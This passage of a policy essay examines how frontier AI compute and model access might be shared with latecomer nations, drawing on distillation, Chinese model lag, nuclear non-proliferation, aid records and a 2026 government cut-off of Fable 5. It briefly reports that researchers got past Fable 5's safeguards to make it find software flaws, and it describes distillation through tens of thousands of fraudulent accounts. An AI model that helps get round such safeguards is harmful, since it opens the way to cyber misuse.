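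Distillation can help followers catch up but cannot put them ahead, because a company cannot distil a model that nobody has trained. If none of the ten small holders could build a frontier model and nobody else had one, distillation would not help them. It is a bigger problem for a restricted frontier that shares access with everyone, because any customer can collect a model's answers and train on them. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms of service, but enforcement is difficult. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, reports that Anthropic has accused four Chinese companies of collecting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly switched nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release.

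### How far Chinese open models trail

Chinese developers provide the best evidence of how far a country can get with a small share of compute. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen, on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. The best open-weight models from any country trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI.

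*How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 sets of test questions, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public questions but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the longer estimate is probably more accurate.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that it rivalled leading American models on important tests. Ten weeks earlier, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US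 Frontier?* (2026). According to SCSP, K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's index, against 163 for Fable 5.

The gap may have widened again since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be up to nine months, and blamed export controls, China's still-maturing chips and a crackdown on distillation.

Lack of compute is probably the main reason Chinese developers trail. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. People disagree more about why the lag is so short. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. SCSP's report notes that test scores cannot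 distinguish between the two explanations.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask instead what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, data and researchers, and would continue. The part that depends on American models would slow down too, because there would be less to copy. Limits on frontier training in the United States might therefore slow its followers more than the present lag suggests, provided the followers had not already learned enough to continue by themselves.

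The Chinese record suggests that the sharp minimum in the opening example is too simple. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute ends up only months behind, so a holder just below the minimum would still pose a risk. If a model becomes able to help someone make a pandemic virus, the world would have four to nine months to prepare before others have the same capability.

Downloads can then spread an open model much further. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, that running or retraining the largest open models still takes substantial compute and expertise. They therefore expect the danger from misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Compute allocation therefore has some influence over who can misuse a downloaded model, but much less than over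 who can train a new one. An equal national share of 89,000 H100-equivalents would be more than enough to run a downloaded model.

### Would refusing shares provoke new programmes?

Countries that cannot get compute or access may try harder to build their own. After the United States stopped sharing nuclear information in 1946, Britain decided in 1947 to make its own bomb and tested one in 1952. Leicht's essay responds to a similar shock. AsiaOne reports that Chinese authorities encourage distillation, which helps developers cope with the shortage of advanced chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that denying China compute has not kept it behind, because its gap with the United States shrank from more than a year to two or three months while the United States tightened its controls.

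The last argument is weaker than it looks. The gap might have closed without the controls, and Epoch AI's index has never shown it below four months. Epoch AI also thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because Chinese companies will struggle to get enough chips. It is far less certain about the longer term, partly because China may learn to make more chips itself. Leicht reports that this possibility is one reason Washington has hesitated to cut off sales.

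Refusing to share compute is most likely to provoke a response from countries that can afford one. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN has announced plans for up to 600,000 advanced chips, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), while Mistral's largest new cluster in France has 13,800. A serious attempt at a frontier programme costs $500 billion, so most latecomers could not start one however much they resented being refused.

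Suppose that giving a country frontier compute would certainly create a developer with a 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. Refusing might provoke the country into creating a developer anyway, in a hurry and with a 4% risk. Refusing is then safer as long as the chance of provoking the country is below one half. That chance is close to zero for Zambia but could be much higher for a coalition led by the European Union, which is a reason to offer such a coalition a role in an existing project before it starts its own.

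### Limits on shared cloud compute

Countries could also share compute through a cloud service that bans frontier training. The operator would keep the chips and rent time on them to hospitals, universities and businesses. Reaching 10²⁷ operations within a year would take about 80,000 H100s, so the operator could easily notice a customer attempting it and could cap each account at, say, 1,000 chips.

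A determined customer might open 80 accounts. Anthropic has reported thousands of fake accounts used for distillation, but training is harder to disguise. Someone collecting a model's answers can use each account separately, whereas chips training one model together must keep exchanging data. An operator could catch or obstruct this by watching or slowing traffic between accounts. Methods for training across distant sites may make training easier to disguise. France and the University of Bristol are developing such methods so that countries can train models together without moving sensitive data, and Abecassis and colleagues expect concentrated compute to keep only a marginal performance advantage.

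Smaller jobs are harder to control. Denain and Wu's figures imply that 77% to 90% of a developer's spending on research compute goes on work other than final training runs, and much of that work is experiments that may look like ordinary university research. A country could run these experiments on the shared cloud and save its own chips for the final run. Someone could also use a small allowance to remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. A cap on large runs would prevent neither, so the operator would need to check who its customers were and what they were doing.

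These limits work only while the operator controls the hardware. A government that owns the data centre, or can seize it, can remove the cap and link the chips together. Leaving control with the operator makes users dependent on it, though less so if the operator is an international body that may refuse only large training runs and specified misuse.

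## Would promised benefits be delivered?

A latecomer that accepts a restricted frontier gives up its programme now but receives most of its access and income later. This creates a commitment problem, because the leader cannot credibly promise benefits that it will later have little reason to provide. While the latecomer is close behind, the leader has good reason to be generous, since a disappointed rival might start racing again. Once the latecomer has closed its laboratories, lost its best researchers and fallen years behind, the leader loses little by cutting off the benefits, and no court can make a superpower restore them. A latecomer that foresees this may refuse to sign, even if both sides would gain from a deal that lasted.

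### Sharing technology instead of paying

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) look for a deal that both sides would want to keep even if nobody could enforce it. In their model, a leader and a laggard each develop technology that can harm both. The laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can go back to racing. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully.

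An invented example shows why such a deal might hold. Suppose winning the race is worth 100 to either country. A latecomer one year behind has a 40% chance of winning, and each additional year behind lowers that chance by ten percentage points. The latecomer also gains 5 from the ordinary products of its own research, whether or not it wins. The leader offers a steady supply of older technology, which keeps the gap constant and is worth 40 to the latecomer over the life of the deal. The leader loses only 8 of its advantage by sharing, because it can still use whatever it shares.

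| Gap | Latecomer's gain from racing | Leader's expected loss from a race | Result of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 45 | 40 | The latecomer refuses and races |
| Two years | 35 | 30 | The deal holds |
| Three years | 25 | 20 | The deal holds |
| Four years | 15 | 10 | The leader stops sharing |
| Five years | 5 | 0 | The leader never shares |

When the gap is one year, the latecomer has too good a chance of winning to accept 40. At two or three years, it prefers the technology to a race, and the leader prefers to supply it. If a leader three years ahead stopped sharing, the gap would widen to four years and the latecomer would race. The leader would then expect to lose 10, more than the 8 it saved by not sharing. But a leader four years ahead can let the gap widen to five, where it would lose nothing from a race. The latecomer then still does its own research, which may cause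 accidents. Stafford and Trager reach the same general conclusion, that when technological preeminence is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

Paying a latecomer to stop research can fail where sharing technology would work. Suppose the leader offers cash for each year the latecomer does no research. The leader pays only at the end of each year, because the latecomer could take an advance payment and race. But without research or shared technology, the latecomer falls another year behind each time, and once the gap reaches five years, the leader has nothing to fear and stops paying. A latecomer four years behind therefore expects no payment for another year of restraint, so it races at once. The leader can foresee this and won't pay a latecomer that is about to race anyway. So a latecomer three years behind also expects no payment and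 races, and the same reasoning applies at two years, which means the deal collapses before the first payment.

This argument works backwards from the last payment, so it is weaker if nobody can predict when the last payment will come. An arrangement based on cash payments might last a long time if the leader were pulling ahead only slowly.

Each side also needs some way to notice cheating. Stafford and Trager find that neither has to monitor the other perfectly, but how quickly they detect cheating may matter. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms agree to slow down, and either can cheat for a time *L* before its rival finds out. If the danger from the technology is low enough, they race no matter how quickly they can detect cheating. If it is high enough, they can hold back no matter how long detection takes. In between, restraint lasts only if *L* is below a certain limit. The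 paper suggests that an outside evaluator such as METR could track a firm's research from inside the firm.

Measuring what the leader has shared is harder than the example implies. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) objects that knowledge can't be handed over in units like a commodity, because it consists of evidence and a framework for interpreting it. A leader could deliver thousands of pages on a training method but withhold the experience needed to make it work. A treaty could guard against this by requiring a test of whether the latecomer's own engineers can reproduce a result.

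### What latecomers would have to keep

The deal lasts only while the latecomer could resume the race. The latecomer therefore has to keep skilled researchers, large data centres and fairly recent knowledge, but restricting the frontier is meant to limit that combination to a few actors.

The added risk could still be modest. Three developers with a 2% risk each have a combined risk of 5.9%. Suppose a European coalition has no frontier developer but stays ready to start one, with a 10% chance of doing so. If its developer would also carry a 2% risk, the coalition raises the total to 6.1%, compared with 7.8% if the developer had been active from the beginning. Ten such coalitions would raise the total to 7.7%, about as much as one active developer.

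A more serious drawback is that most latecomers could not resume racing if the leader broke its promise. Zambia, for example, cannot threaten to build a frontier developer, so the leader has no selfish reason to keep a promise to it. On its own, the bargain would send benefits to the European Union, and perhaps to Japan and India, but little to the countries that need them most. Stronger latecomers could help by insisting on one treaty for everyone, under which breaking a promise to any member counts as breaking it to all. But Germany might not restart an expensive programme because Zambia had lost its access.

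A latecomer can also threaten to cut off supplies or market access instead of threatening to race. The Netherlands can withhold chipmaking machines, the Democratic Republic of the Congo can withhold cobalt, and India can close its market. These threets need no frontier compute, so they avoid the conflict with safety. But each may work only once, because the leader will then look for other suppliers, and advanced AI may help it find substitutes.

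### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known exchange of technology for restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union mainly wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected to a treaty that would permanently divide countries into those with nuclear weapons and those without, and won concessions. Article IV commits members to help one another use nuclear energy peacefully. Article VI commits them, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In return, the other members forgo nuclear weapons and let the IAEA inspect their nuclear facilities.

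In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them now. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason so few countries built them. West Germany and Japan could also rely on American protection, and a bomb was expensive to build. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, while North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

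Japan comes closest to the laggard in Stafford and Trager's model. It has an advanced nuclear industry and enough separated plutonium at home for about a thousand bombs, all under inspection, yet it has never built one. Ukraine gave up its means of enforcement in 1994, when it agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory. In return, it received fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Moscow had controlled the launch codes, so the warheads might not have protected Ukraine. Even so, a government deciding whether to give up an AI programme will probably remember that Russia broke its assurances.

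### Did civilian aid spread the bomb?

Sharing peaceful nuclear technology may have encouraged the weapons programmes it was meant to prevent. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, raised the odds. The cases in Fuhrmann's *Atomic Assistance* include American aid to Iran before 1979, Soviet aid to Libya, and French, Italian and Brazilian exports to Iraq.

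Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues responded to Fuhrmann's article in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2010). In his own research, Kroenig blames proliferation on a narrower kind of help, such as equipment for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. If he is right, suppliers could safely share a great deal as long as they held back a few critical technologies.

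*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) argues that although a nuclear energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build, it also creates political obstacles. Foreign purchases, visible reactors and inspections give intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country with nuclear power stations has more to lose from sanctions. Miller found that countries with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they did seek them, to succeed.

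The two findings are compatible, because Fuhrmann counted cooperation agreements while Miller looked at whether a country was generating nuclear electricity or building reactors for it. A country could sign several agreements and never build a power station. Some governments may also have sought civilian help because they already wanted a bomb. For AI, Miller's argument is another reason to prefer continuing access, which a country would lose by cheating, to a one-time gift of chips. But the risk of losing access gives only the recipient, not the leader, a reason to keep its promises.

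Nuclear suppliers also did not reliably reward restraint. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* finds that they gave nuclear help mostly for strategic reasons, such as strengthening allies and befriending their enemies' enemies. It finds very little evidence that non-proliferation norms guided them. In 2008 the United States and other suppliers opened civilian nuclear trade with India, which had tested nuclear weapons and never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries that had given up the bomb had reason to question what their restraint had earned them. An AI leader might likewise send the best models to its friends, regardless of what an AI treaty promised countries in good standing.

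The unequal status still causes resentment. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without nuclear weapons could no longer let it lapse if the nuclear powers did not disarm. Those powers have dismantled most of their Cold War arsenals, but about 12,000 warheads remain worldwide. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty to ban nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. An AI treaty with no date for ending its founders' privileges would probably cause a similar dispute.

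### Why AI may be harder

A country that pauses AI research in return for promised benefits can threaten to resume if they aren't delivered, but that threat may lose its force within a few years, just when the largest benefits are due. Once the leader has built superintelligence, a latecomer that resumes research may achieve nothing. The threat behind a nuclear bargain can last for generations, because a country that resumes its programme after thirty years can still build a bomb that deters its enemies.

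Inspectors can also separate civilian from military work more easily in nuclear technology than in AI. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5%, while a bomb typically needs about 90%, and the IAEA can weigh and test the material. A single AI model may help design medicines, write software and do AI research, so sharing older models could bring a laggard closer to the technology it promised not to pursue. Inspectors also cannot count copies of a model's weights the way they can count chips.

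Latecomers would also have less protection. Germany and Japan gave up the option of building nuclear weapons under an American promise to defend them, backed by American troops on their soil. No government has offered other countries a comparable guarantee against a rival's superintelligence, and it is unclear what one would involve.

### The record of international giving

Foreign aid is a fair test of what rich countries do when recipients have no way to enforce a promise. In 1970 the UN General Assembly asked rich countries to give 0.7% of national income each year. In 2023, five of 31 donor countries met the target, according to the OECD. In 2024 only four did: Norway, Luxembourg, Sweden and Denmark. Together, donors gave about 0.33% of their national income that year, less than half the target. In mid-2025 the OECD expected aid to fall by another 9% to 17% that year.

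Domestic law has not made such promises secure. Britain wrote the 0.7% target into law in 2015, but its government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and announced in 2025 that it would fall to 0.3%. The law only required ministers to explain a shortfall to Parliament. Within about two months of taking office in 2025, a new American administration cancelled most programmes run by USAID, the government's main aid agency, and clinics that had not broken any agreement lost their funding.

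Other promised help arrived late. Rich countries had pledged $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020 and first reached that sum in 2022. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. It fell short partly because India, where COVAX had ordered many of its doses, restricted exports when infections surged at home.

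Countries can keep giving for decades even when no threat compels them. Norway and Sweden have met the aid target for most of the past fifty years, and the American programme against HIV, which began in 2003, has saved millions of lives under presidents of both parties. But only four of 31 donors meet the target, and a latecomer that gives up a frontier programme needs better odds than that. Under MacAskill's plan, a hypothetical profit of $1 trillion would give each person in a country of 60 million $14 a year. If the project delivered only the share of its promise that donors delivered of their target in 2024, each person would get less than $7.

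### Losing access to Fable 5

Sharing access costs a leader less than giving money, but the leader can cut it off. Critics of benefit sharing fear that the leader could use this power to coerce recipients.

Cut-offs of this kind had begun by 2025. That July, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. In September, Anthropic stopped selling its models to companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners were from China or other countries where it does not offer its services.

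The much larger cut-off that prompted Leicht's essay followed in 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order, and Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, calls it the first export control to target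 specific AI models.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past some of Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but it also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

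American organisations regained access first. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June, four days before the controls ended, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still discussing access for its foreign partners. An earlier version had been available to 200 institutions in 15 countries, according to Dominican Republic Post's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. It quotes President Macron of France calling the American reaction "in some regards strictly nationalist". Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that even G7 allies would get no exemption.

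The United States is not known to have demanded anything from foreign governments, so this was not coercion of them. Anthropic was the party that changed its behaviour, promising officials earlier access to new models and computing power for government testing. Still, foreign users lost a service overnight, and they may have got it back sooner because Americans had lost it too. If Anthropic could have verified users' nationality, the government could have cut off only foreigners and faced far less pressure at home to relent.

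Washington's control did not end with the order. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns American developers that, until Congress acts, the government can suspend their main products with little notice. A foreign hospital that depends on those products is in a weaker position than the developers because it cannot lobby Congress or vote.

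A cut-off does have a downside for the leader. Hsiao (2026), in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*, reported within a week of the crackdown that other countries were looking for their own AI. Leicht's $500 billion project would carry out the threat that Stafford and Trager's bargain relies on, but Leicht did not expect anyone to build it.

### Shares and escrow

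Owning shares would give latecomers a legal claim to income instead of a pledge. If they held the same kind of shares as everyone else, the company could not skip their dividends without also skipping those of its American investors. But a host government can single out foreigners. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves because Russia had invaded Ukraine. An invasion is a far better reason to freeze assets than wanting to save money, but the episode shows that the safety of assets held abroad depends on relations with the country that holds them.

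Sharing the winner's gains, for example through a windfall clause, could also reduce the incentive to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* recommends making developers privately liable for harm as well, but both measures work only if someone can collect from a winner that may have superintelligence and a government's backing.

A latecomer that received all the shares on signing could sell them and restart its programme, while a leader that was meant to hand them over across twenty years could stop after five. An escrow agent, a third party that holds property until both sides meet their obligations, could release some shares each year after inspectors found no breach. However, shares in an American company remain subject to American law wherever the agent keeps them. The leader could instead deposit gold or the bonds of a country outside the dispute, but it would have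 to do so while it still feared a race. These assets would keep their value even if the leader broke the agreement.

### A model in reserve

Joint custody could protect access in a similar way. MacAskill's plan to divide the encrypted weights among the founders would make it hard for any one founder to take a model, but would not stop the founders from refusing to serve outsiders. Latecomers would be safer if an international body held a complete copy of the weights and the chips to run it, and had to run it if the leader withdrew access without good cause.

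The IAEA already does something like this with nuclear fuel. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large power reactor, for members that lose their supply for political reasons. Unlike stored uranium, an AI model goes out of date, so the leader would have to deposit new models regularly, perhaps a year after releasing them. The leader would in effect be sharing older technology to keep its lead over latecomers constant, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain, but the latecomers wouldn't have to train anything themselves.

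The custodian would have to run the model as a service and keep the weights to itself, because any member given the weights could remove the safeguards. A second copy would also give thieves another target, and the country hosting the data centre could seize it. The leader might stop making deposits, but latecomers would then still have a recent model and some warning, unlike Fable 5's users.

### Several suppliers

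A country with several suppliers has less to fear from any one of them. Cody (2026) argues in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* that the restrictions on Fable 5 were hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That is plausible, but the government lifted the restrictions only after Anthropic had added safeguards, so the alternatives may not have been decisive.

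A country's access depends more on governments than on companies. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration was directing access to models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. Suppose each government has a 10% chance of cutting a country off in any given year. A country that buys from three American companies then has a 10% chance of losing all three at once. Adding a Chinese supplier reduces the chance of losing everything to 1% if the two governments decide independently. They may not. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) describes both as tightening their control over frontier models, and in a serious crisis each might keep its best systems at home.

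Competition between suppliers can also weaken safeguards. Miller cites research finding that rivalry among nuclear exporters led to a race to the bottom in export standards. An AI supplier trying to win customers from a rival might likewise ask them fewer questions about their plans. Common rules on misuse would limit this, provided they left each supplier free to serve countries that another had cut off for political reasons.

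The United States and China both already have frontier developers, so latecomers could buy from both without increasing the number of developers. A single worldwide project would remove that choice, so it would need an independent custodian, or some other protection outside its founders' control, more than any other design would.
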